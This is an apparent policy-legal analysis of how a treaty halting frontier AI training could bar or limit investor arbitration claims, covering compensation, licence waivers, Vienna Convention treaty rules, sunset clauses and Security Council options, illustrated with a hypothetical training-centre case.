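A halt agreement could bar investors from bringing arbitration claims under investment treaties over a covered halt, and provide that no party owes compensation under those treaties for one. An order would be a covered halt to the extent that it suspends or limits AI training above the threshold in Annex A, implements a capability finding, and stays within the scope and maximum length that the finding allows. The Certification Panel would decide within 14 days of an order whether it meets this definition. Its certificate would bind every tribunal, and no party could veto it. If the Technical Body reversed the finding, the order would remain a covered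 halt for 30 days. Investors could claim for losses that a continued halt caused after that. An order would not be a covered halt if it treated a foreign-owned developer less favourably than a domestic or state-owned developer doing comparable training. The Panel would decide any complaint about this within 90 days and withdraw its certificate if the complaint was justified. The bar on claims and compensation would not apply to the seizure, destruction or forced transfer of chips, model weights or other property.

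Paragraph 1 is a carve-out, and its second half expressly rules out compensation, which addresses the problem in *Eco Oro*. The paragraph applies only to investment treaties. A developer could still go to the national courts, as the telecoms operator TDC NET did in Denmark, and State H could still choose to pay compensation.

The words "to the extent that" in paragraph 2 allow a tribunal to exclude claims over only part of an order. If the finding called for a stop to frontier training and State H closed the whole building, the developer could claim for the income it would have earned by running existing models, but not for the lost training.

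The Panel in paragraph 3 would compare the order with the finding and would not reconsider the science. It is separate from the Technical Body because a body that had announced a danger would have an interest in defending whatever governments did about it. The ban on vetoes addresses a problem in MIRI's draft, which lets either the United States or China block the technical body's decisions. The developer in the worked case is American, so under that rule the United States could expose State H to a $3.1 billion claim by vetoing one certificate.

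The 30 days in paragraph 4 give State H time to study a reversal and restart the centre safely. In the earlier example of a reversal in the fifth month, the developer could claim for the last 12 months of the halt, or about $2.1 billion. The clause would remove the financial pressure to lift the halt while the finding stood and restore that pressure once the finding no longer stood.

Developers would then have a strong reason to seek a reversal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects companies to work hard to meet whatever condition would relax an agreement, whether or not the danger had passed. Others might work just as hard to keep the limits in place after AI became safe to develop. A reversal should therefore depend on a published test that neither the developer nor State H runs.

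Paragraph 5 targets governments that use a safety finding to help their own companies, as Canada used its export ban in *S.D. Myers*. It would apply to State H if a state-backed laboratory kept training. It would work less well if the foreign-owned centre was the only one in the country and the government planned to license a domestic replacement later. The Panel would then need the power to reopen the question when State H issued the new licence.

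### Whether governments should pay developers

A government could bar treaty claims and still compensate developers under its own law. One reason to compensate them is fairness, since State H licensed the centre and the developer may have obeyed every rule. If a halt protects everyone in the world, it seems harsh to put most of the cost on the owners of a few buildings. A national scheme could also pay domestic developers, who would lose just as much but have no treaty to rely on.

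Payment could also make a halt work better. Owners who expect a fair price have a reason to declare their chips rather than hide them, move them abroad or fight the order in court. MIRI's draft includes money for chip owners for this reason. Governments might also find it easier to join an agreement if their largest companies were not campaigning against it.

The main objection to compensating investors is the cost. If fifty centres like the one in the worked case stopped for 18 months, compensation at $3.1 billion each would come to $155 billion. Governments that had to pay that much might never agree to a halt. Construction workers, software firms that had planned around the next model, and many others would also lose money, and no one proposes to compensate them all.

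Compensation can also encourage companies to build what governments may soon have to close, a problem economists call moral hazard. The centre in the worked case cost $10 billion, is worth $15 billion if it can train frontier models, and would sell for $6 billion after a permanent ban. Suppose the developer had expected a 60 per cent chance of such a ban soon after opening. Without compensation, the centre would be worth $9.6 billion on average, less than it cost, and the developer would not build it. If the government promised to pay full market value, the centre would be worth $15 billion to the developer with or without a ban. Even a promise to refund only the developer's unrecovered costs would raise the average to $12 billion, and the developer would go ahead.

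But a government that pays investors nothing may close more than it needs to, or leave a halt in place because nobody in the ministry has a reason to review it. An international finding would reduce the risk of closing too much at the start, but not the risk of keeping the halt in place too long.

A cut-off date would remove much of the moral hazard. Governments could refund what developers spent before the halt agreement became public and refuse to pay for anything they built later, much as Germany's Constitutional Court protected only investments that operators made before the nuclear moratorium. The case for refunding those costs is much stronger than the case for paying expected profits, because a refund is fair to developers who relied on the old rules, while paying profits would insure them against a danger that their own industry had warned about.

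A halt agreement could have other states help State H pay for closing training centres. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a similar arrangement. Since 1991, richer countries have paid into a fund under the treaty that helps developing countries replace banned chemicals. MIRI's draft would already require the United States and China to finance the technical body, but it would not require them to finance compensation for halts.

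Another possibility is political risk insurance, which pays investors for losses from events such as expropriation. Mehranvar, who wants to end investor arbitration, recommends it. The investor pays for the cover, at a price agreed when the investment is made. But the market may be too small for frontier AI. The World Bank Group's insurer, MIGA, issued a little over $8 billion in new guarantees in its 2024 financial year, less than the cost of this one centre. Its expropriation cover also generally excludes ordinary non-discriminatory regulation, which is how State H would describe the halt. And when MIGA pays an investor, it can take over the investor's claim against the government.

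### Waivers as a licence condition

State H could ask the developer to give up its claims before building. The operating licence might include a term that the holder will not seek compensation for a halt that implements a capability finding. The developer could then decide whether the project was still worth $10 billion, or ask for something in return, such as cheaper power.

Tribunals might not enforce every waiver. An American dredging company had promised in a contract with Mexico not to seek its own government's help. In 1926 a claims commission held the company to that promise in disputes about the contract, but said the company could not waive its government's right to object to breaches of international law. In *Aguas del Tunari v. Bolivia* (2005), a dispute over a city's water supply, the tribunal refused to read an unclear contract term as a waiver of ICSID arbitration. State H would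 therefore need a waiver that explicitly names treaty claims. The Singapore company would also need to sign it, because a promise by the local operator might not bind its shareholder.

A waiver would be easier to defend if it covered only capability halts and left the developer free to sue over seizure or discrimination. It would also be easier to defend if the developer accepted it before buying land, when doing so would be a business decision. A developer that first receives the demand after spending $10 billion could reasonably say that it had no choice.

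A small country acting alone would struggle to make developers waive investor claims, since they could build in a neighbouring country that did not require a waiver. If the halt agreement required all its members to include the same condition in their licences, developers could avoid it only by building in a non-member country.

### Germany's coal contracts

A 2020 German law set 2038 as the latest date for ending coal-fired power. In February 2021, the government signed a contract in which the companies that mined and burned lignite, a soft brown coal, gave up legal claims over the phase-out, including investor arbitration. In return, the government promised RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG, which had Czech owners, up to €1.75 billion.

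The German government got a timetable that the companies would not challenge, but it may not have got a good price. The European Commission opened an investigation in 2021 because it doubted that the payments were limited to what was necessary, and it approved RWE's share only at the end of 2023. By then RWE had agreed to stop burning lignite in 2030 instead of 2038 for the same €2.6 billion, which suggests that the last eight years of burning it were worth less than the original deal implied.

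LEAG's payment came to include a safeguard against this. In 2024 the German government said that €1.2 billion would cover costs the company would face in any case, and that it would receive the remaining €550 million only if its plants would otherwise have stayed profitable. A halt agreement could similarly have governments refund the costs of idle chips during the halt, then wait to see what similar chips earned elsewhere before paying anything more, so that neither side would have to rely on a forecast.

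Germany held auctions in which owners of hard coal plants bid the payment they would accept for closing. The first, in 2020, closed about 4.8 gigawatts of capacity for €317 million. The average price was about €66,000 per megawatt, although the law allowed up to €165,000. One winning bid was for Vattenfall's power station in Hamburg, over which the company had earlier brought a claim against Germany. Competition held the price down because owners who asked for too much risked having to close later without payment.

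An auction would not suit an emergency halt, because every frontier centre would have to stop at once and so no owner would have to compete. Governments could hold one earlier, to buy surplus chips or pay some developers to retire their oldest centres. The lignite contracts would also be hard to copy after a capability finding, since Germany negotiated for more than a year over plants that would keep running for many more years. State H might have only days, so it would have to agree the price and the waiver when it licensed the centre.

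## Making an exclusion apply to existing investment treaties

A clause in a halt agreement does not automatically change the older treaties under which investors sue. In the worked case, the arbitrators would get their authority from the 1990s treaty between State H and Singapore. If State H relied on a later agreement that barred the claim, the arbitrators would ask whether that agreement had changed the older treaty and whether Singapore had consented to the change.

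The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains most of the rules on how treaties change and end. Some countries, including the United States, never ratified it but accept most of its rules as customary law.

### When a later treaty prevails

Under Article 30, if the same countries are parties to two treaties on the same subject, the earlier one applies only as far as it is compatible with the later one. If State H and Singapore both joined a halt agreement that barred investor claims over certain halts, the older treaty's offer of arbitration would no longer cover those halts.

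The developer would reply that the two treaties have different subjects, since one concerns AI safety and the other investment. A similar argument helped Achmea early in its dispute with Slovakia. In 2010, the tribunal held that the EU treaties had not displaced the investment treaty, partly because the EU treaties and the investment treaty did not cover the same subject. Years later, the EU court ruled against such arbitrations.

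An express clause on investor arbitration would make that argument much weaker. But if the halt agreement never mentioned investors, as in MIRI's draft, State H would have to argue that its duty to halt training was incompatible with its duty to compensate the developer. It could do both, so a tribunal would probably find no conflict.

The older treaty may also contain a clause that preserves whichever rule is better for the investor. The Energy Charter Treaty has one, and the Vattenfall tribunal relied on it when rejecting Germany's objection based on the Achmea judgment. *Mismatched Commitments* (Peat, Hailes and Zhao 2025), a paper on reforming investment arbitration, recommends that a reform treaty expressly suspend any such clause, and a halt agreement could do the same.

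### Changes among some members of a larger treaty

Article 41 matters when the investor relies on a treaty with many members, such as a regional trade agreement. Two or more members can change the treaty between themselves if the treaty allows it. If the treaty neither allows nor forbids the change, the change must leave the other members' rights and duties intact and must not undermine the purpose of the treaty as a whole. The members making the change must normally notify the others.

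According to Tienhaara and colleagues, New Zealand has signed side letters with some of its partners in the trade agreement that replaced the TPP, removing investor arbitration between them. State H and Singapore could sign a much narrower letter that excluded only AI halts from arbitration. This would be riskier under a treaty that covered only investment, because the developer could argue that arbitration was central to the treaty's purpose.

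Changing the rules on enforcement would be harder. If a tribunal disregarded the exclusion and ordered State H to pay, the halt agreement could forbid its members to enforce the award, but this would alter the ICSID Convention among only some of the Convention's members. Governments have discussed a comparable change that would let parties appeal against ICSID awards. According to UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group III on the work of its fifty-fourth session* (2026), ICSID's secretariat took no position on whether that would be lawful. Even if such a change were lawful, courts in ICSID countries outside the halt agreement would still have to enforce the award.

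### Joint interpretations

State H and Singapore could instead issue a joint statement interpreting the treaty, without amending it. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, a tribunal must take their agreed interpretation into account but does not have to follow it.

Some treaties make their parties' joint interpretations binding, as NAFTA did. In 2001 the United States, Canada and Mexico declared that NAFTA's promise of fair and equitable treatment required no more than the customary minimum standard. The *Pope & Talbot* tribunal thought the declaration looked more like an amendment than an interpretation, but NAFTA tribunals went on to apply it.

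A tribunal could make the same objection to a statement about AI halts. The two governments could plausibly declare that a good-faith halt following an international finding is not indirect expropriation, because their treaty does not define that term. But they would struggle to interpret a promise to arbitrate all investment disputes as excluding disputes about AI.

Governments would also have to act before a dispute begins. In *Sanum v. Laos*, a casino investor from Macau brought a claim against Laos. China and Laos then exchanged letters stating that their investment treaty did not apply to Macau. In 2016, Singapore's Court of Appeal refused to let the letters change the outcome because the governments had written them after the dispute began.

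### Amending or ending the treaty

State H and Singapore could avoid the argument over interpretation by amending their treaty with a short protocol that bars claims over covered halts. A tribunal would have to apply the protocol to any claim filed after it took effect. The protocol would probably not stop a claim the developer had already filed, because the consent to arbitrate becomes final when a claim is filed.

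The difficulty is the number of treaties. A halt agreement with 40 members would contain 780 pairs of countries. Many pairs have no investment treaty, but each pair that has one would have to negotiate and ratify its own protocol.

Ending the treaty goes further than a halt requires, because the developer would also lose its protection against seizure. Two governments can end a treaty by consent at any time, and either can usually withdraw on its own after giving notice. According to Mehranvar, South Africa, India, Indonesia, Ecuador and Bolivia have ended or let lapse most or all of their treaties that provide for investor arbitration.

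A state that withdraws from a treaty unilaterally normally remains bound by a sunset clause, which continues the treaty's protection for existing investments. Mehranvar puts the usual period at 10 to 20 years. If State H had to give one year's notice and the clause ran for 15 years, the training centre would stay protected for 16 years after notice. Because developers replace AI chips every few years, the two sides might also dispute whether chips bought after the treaty ended were part of the original investment.

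### How EU states cancelled their sunset clauses

After the Achmea judgment, 23 EU countries signed an agreement in May 2020 to end more than 100 investment treaties among themselves. They also cancelled the sunset clauses, including those in treaties that had already ended. Mehranvar recommends the agreement as a model for countries that want to end several treaties at once.

The developer could object that a sunset clause is meant to outlast the treaty, and that it relied on this promise when it invested. The text of the Vienna Convention favours the governments, because it lets countries that end a treaty agree on the consequences. It limits their power to revoke a right they have given to an outsider only when that outsider is another state. The developer would answer that investment treaties give rights to investors directly. A tribunal would probably take this argument more seriously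 if State H and Singapore cancelled the clause when a halt was already imminent.

The 2020 agreement did not cover every treaty between EU countries, because Austria, Finland and Sweden did not sign. It also declared that the old arbitration clauses had not applied since both countries in a treaty were EU members. This was meant to help governments in pending cases, but tribunals have generally refused to drop cases that investors had already filed.

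### Withdrawals from the Energy Charter Treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty has a sunset clause that protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. Italy left the treaty on 1 January 2016, so investments made there before that date are protected until 2036. Italy rejected Rockhopper's application to produce oil later that January, after it had left the treaty, but Rockhopper was still able to sue in 2017 and to file a second claim in 2025.

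France, Germany and Poland left the Energy Charter Treaty in December 2023, and the EU left in June 2025. The EU appears to expect claims under the treaty's sunset clause. When it joined a UN convention on transparency in 2025, it made a reservation about disputes under the treaty that expressly mentions claims brought through that clause, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Transparency in Treaty-based Investor-State Arbitration*.

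In June 2024 the EU and nearly all of its members tried to block claims by EU investors against EU countries under the Energy Charter Treaty. They declared that the treaty "cannot and never could serve as a legal basis for intra-EU arbitration proceedings" (quoted in Gantz 2024, *Does the EU's Exit From the Energy Charter Treaty Foreshadow the Demise of ISDS?*). They also negotiated an agreement among themselves that the sunset clause does not support such claims.

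The words "never could" present the declaration as an explanation of what the treaty had always meant. If a tribunal accepted that, the declaration would also defeat claims that investors had already filed. But it does not stop a British or Japanese investor from using the sunset clause against Germany until December 2043, because neither Britain nor Japan agreed to the declaration.

In November 2026, governments and campaigners were still looking for ways to deal with sunset clauses together, according to the Asser Institute's *Ending ISDS to deliver the transition away from fossil fuels* (2026).

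### How tribunals and foreign courts have responded

Most tribunals have rejected the argument that EU law deprives them of jurisdiction. The best-known exception is *Green Power v. Spain* (2022), in which the tribunal held that EU law took priority over the Energy Charter Treaty and dismissed the claim. That tribunal had its legal seat in Stockholm, where EU law applied, whereas ICSID tribunals have no legal seat.

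Courts in the EU have set aside awards made on their territory, and a German court has helped to stop claims before any award. In 2021 the Netherlands asked German courts to review the coal claims by RWE and Uniper, as IISD reported. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the claims were inadmissible under EU law. A halt agreement could require each member to let its courts make similar rulings against its own companies, although a tribunal abroad might not obey them.

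Courts outside the EU have been more willing to help investors. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court let the Micula brothers enforce their award against Romania even though the European Commission had forbidden Romania to pay it. The court reasoned that Britain had accepted a duty to enforce ICSID awards before it joined the EU, and that it owed this duty to every other ICSID member.

Spain has lost similar arguments over awards to renewable-energy investors. Australia's High Court held in 2023 that Spain had waived its immunity from recognition and enforcement by joining the ICSID Convention, although the investors could not seize protected state property. The English Court of Appeal rejected Spain's claim to immunity in 2024. That year, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that American courts could hear enforcement cases against Spain, but it did not decide whether they had to enforce the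 awards.

These rulings would worry a government that relied only on a halt agreement. If Britain did not join the agreement, a British court could reason as the Supreme Court did in *Micula* and enforce an award against State H. But State H might be in a stronger position than the EU governments, which relied mainly on a court's interpretation of general EU law, issued after many investors had already sued. An explicit amendment that took effect before the developer filed its claim would give a tribunal much less reason to accept the case.

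### One agreement that changes many treaties

Countries have already used a single convention to change many investment treaties at once, without renegotiating each one. The *United Nations Convention on Transparency in Treaty-based Investor-State Arbitration*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union in 2025, opens arbitrations under older treaties to public view. It applies automatically when both the host state and the investor's home state have joined, unless one of them has made a reservation.

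It also prevents investors from using a most-favoured-nation clause to avoid the new rules. A halt agreement would need the same protection. Otherwise the developer might argue that State H treated Singaporean investors worse than investors from a country outside the agreement, who could still sue.

Some of the convention's other features would suit a halt agreement badly. A member can exempt a particular treaty at any time, though after joining it must give 12 months' notice. If a halt agreement allowed this, developers would have a reason to lobby for exemptions. The convention also lets the new rules apply when only the host state has joined, if the investor agrees, but no developer would agree to rules that remove its own claim.

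The convention opened for signature in March 2015, but the Dutch Treaty Database lists only nine countries and the EU as having ratified it. The United States, Britain, France and Germany signed but did not ratify. Those countries hesitated over a convention that only makes hearings more open, so one that took away investors' right to sue might be even harder to ratify.

A convention against tax avoidance has had a wider effect. Peat and colleagues found that it had changed 1,798 older tax treaties, mostly through minimum standards that its members had to accept. One optional provision changed only 123 treaties, and even the most popular optional provisions changed only about a third. Members put forward an average of 80 per cent of their tax treaties for change, but some put forward as few as 10 per cent. An exclusion for AI halts should therefore apply to every investment treaty between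 members, not just those each government chooses to include.

### Where the UNCITRAL reform stands

UNCITRAL has worked on reforming investor-state arbitration since 2017 and is drafting a convention that could change many treaties. Countries would choose which reforms to join, then list the treaties they wanted to change. Under the draft that Peat and colleagues examined, a treaty between two countries would change only if both had joined the same reform and listed that treaty.

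In March 2026 negotiators considered what should happen if only one of the two countries in a treaty had listed it. Some objected that a government should not be able to change a treaty alone. They asked for a draft under which the listing government would seek the other's express consent, according to UNCITRAL.

In July 2026 UNCITRAL adopted new procedural rules for these disputes and finalised the statute of a centre that would advise governments. The UN General Assembly was due to consider the statute between October and December, and signing could begin in 2027 (UNCITRAL, 2026). In January 2026 negotiators had agreed that the procedural rules would also form part of a protocol to the draft convention, and that countries could opt into them as one package (UNCITRAL, 2026). Negotiators are still working on a permanent investment tribunal and an appeal body.

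The reform would not exclude claims over AI halts, because it mainly concerns how tribunals work. The draft convention also could not change national investment laws or contracts with investors, according to UNCITRAL's *Draft multilateral instrument on ISDS reform* (2024). If State H had offered arbitration in its own investment law, it would have to amend that law separately.

*Draft Treaty Language* (Güven and Johnson 2019), a submission to UNCITRAL, contains a more direct option: a model agreement for withdrawing consent to arbitration and ending investment treaties. Tienhaara and colleagues want the G7 countries to start a similar agreement and let others join. Their agreement would remove investor arbitration from all the treaties among its members but would not affect pending cases. A halt agreement could use this method to exclude only claims over covered halts.

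### If Singapore joins the halt agreement

Suppose State H and Singapore both ratify a halt agreement before State H orders the 18-month halt. The agreement expressly changes their investment treaty, applies to existing investments, and overrides sunset clauses and any clause that preserves better terms for investors. The Singapore company's $3.1 billion claim should then fail at the jurisdictional stage. It would make no difference whether the United States had joined, because the American parent cannot rely on any treaty with State H.

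If Singapore had signed but not ratified the halt agreement, the exclusion would not normally bind it. The Vienna Convention lets countries apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it takes effect, so the agreement could make the exclusion apply from the date of signature. Some governments cannot accept this without their parliament's approval. Provisional application is also less certain, because a country can usually end it by announcing that it does not intend to join.

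Other companies in the chain of ownership might still be able to sue. If the developer had placed a Dutch company between itself and the Singapore company before building the centre, the Dutch company might have its own claim under a treaty between the Netherlands and State H. The exclusion would bar that claim only if the Netherlands had joined too.

Minority shareholders raise the same problem. If a fund from a country outside the agreement owned 10 per cent of the Singapore company, it might claim about $310 million as its share of the loss. The exclusion would still have removed most of State H's potential liability.

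### If Singapore stays out

A treaty cannot impose duties on a country that has not consented to it. If State H joined the halt agreement and Singapore did not, Article 30 of the Vienna Convention would leave the investment treaty between them in force. State H would then have a duty to the other members to carry out the halt and might have a duty to compensate the Singapore company for it, and the Convention would not release it from either one.

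State H could still use the international finding as evidence that its order was reasonable, as Uruguay used the tobacco convention. It could also offer Singapore a separate protocol that excluded only AI halts. Singapore might accept if it wanted the same protection for itself, or refuse in order to remain an attractive base for holding companies.

That second motive could draw companies towards countries outside the agreement. After Singapore joined, a developer might transfer its shares to a company in a country that had stayed out and had a treaty with State H. If a halt was already foreseeable, State H could object that the transfer was an abuse of rights. Some treaties would also let State H deny protection to a shell company. The halt agreement could not create either defence under a treaty with an outside country.

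State H could reduce this risk through its licences. It could require approval before a frontier training centre changed owners, and refuse transfers to companies from countries that had not accepted the exclusion. It would have to include this condition before the developer built the centre, because a refusal under a new rule could itself lead to a claim that State H had changed the terms unfairly. The condition also would not help with companies from non-accepting countries that already owned part of the project.

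### What a Security Council resolution would add

The UN Security Council could bind countries that had stayed out of the halt agreement, because the UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions. Article 103 of the Charter gives members' Charter obligations priority over their obligations under any other treaty, and the Vienna Convention makes its rules on conflicting treaties subject to that article. In 1992, in a dispute over the Lockerbie bombing, the International Court of Justice provisionally accepted that a binding Council resolution therefore prevailed over an aviation treaty.

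The Council would normally have to find a threat to international peace before adopting such a resolution on AI. Nine of its 15 members would have to vote in favour, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto it. A resolution that only recommended a halt would not take priority over State H's investment treaties.

Even a binding order to stop training might not defeat the developer's claim. State H could obey the Council and still pay compensation, so a tribunal might see no conflict for Article 103 to resolve. The resolution would therefore have to bar the claims expressly. It could also forbid national courts to enforce awards over the halt, and that ban would take priority over their countries' duties under the ICSID Convention.

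The UN Security Council has barred claims before. After the Gulf War, Resolution 687 (1991) required all countries to ensure that nobody in Iraq could claim for contracts disrupted by UN sanctions. That clause protected companies and governments that had obeyed the sanctions from Iraqi claims. A resolution on AI would take claims away from investors who might have done nothing wrong, and courts might read it narrowly. In *Al-Jedda v. United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights said it would expect clear language before concluding that the Council meant countries to violate human rights. A developer could argue that removing property protections should require similarly clear language.

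A Security Council resolution could take effect within days if the permanent members agreed, much faster than states could ratify a treaty. But if the resolution had no end date, the Council would have to vote again to lift the halt, and any permanent member could veto that decision. A veto would keep the bar on claims in place even after reviewers had reversed the capability finding. An expiry date would avoid this, because the halt and the bar on claims would both end unless the Council voted to renew them.
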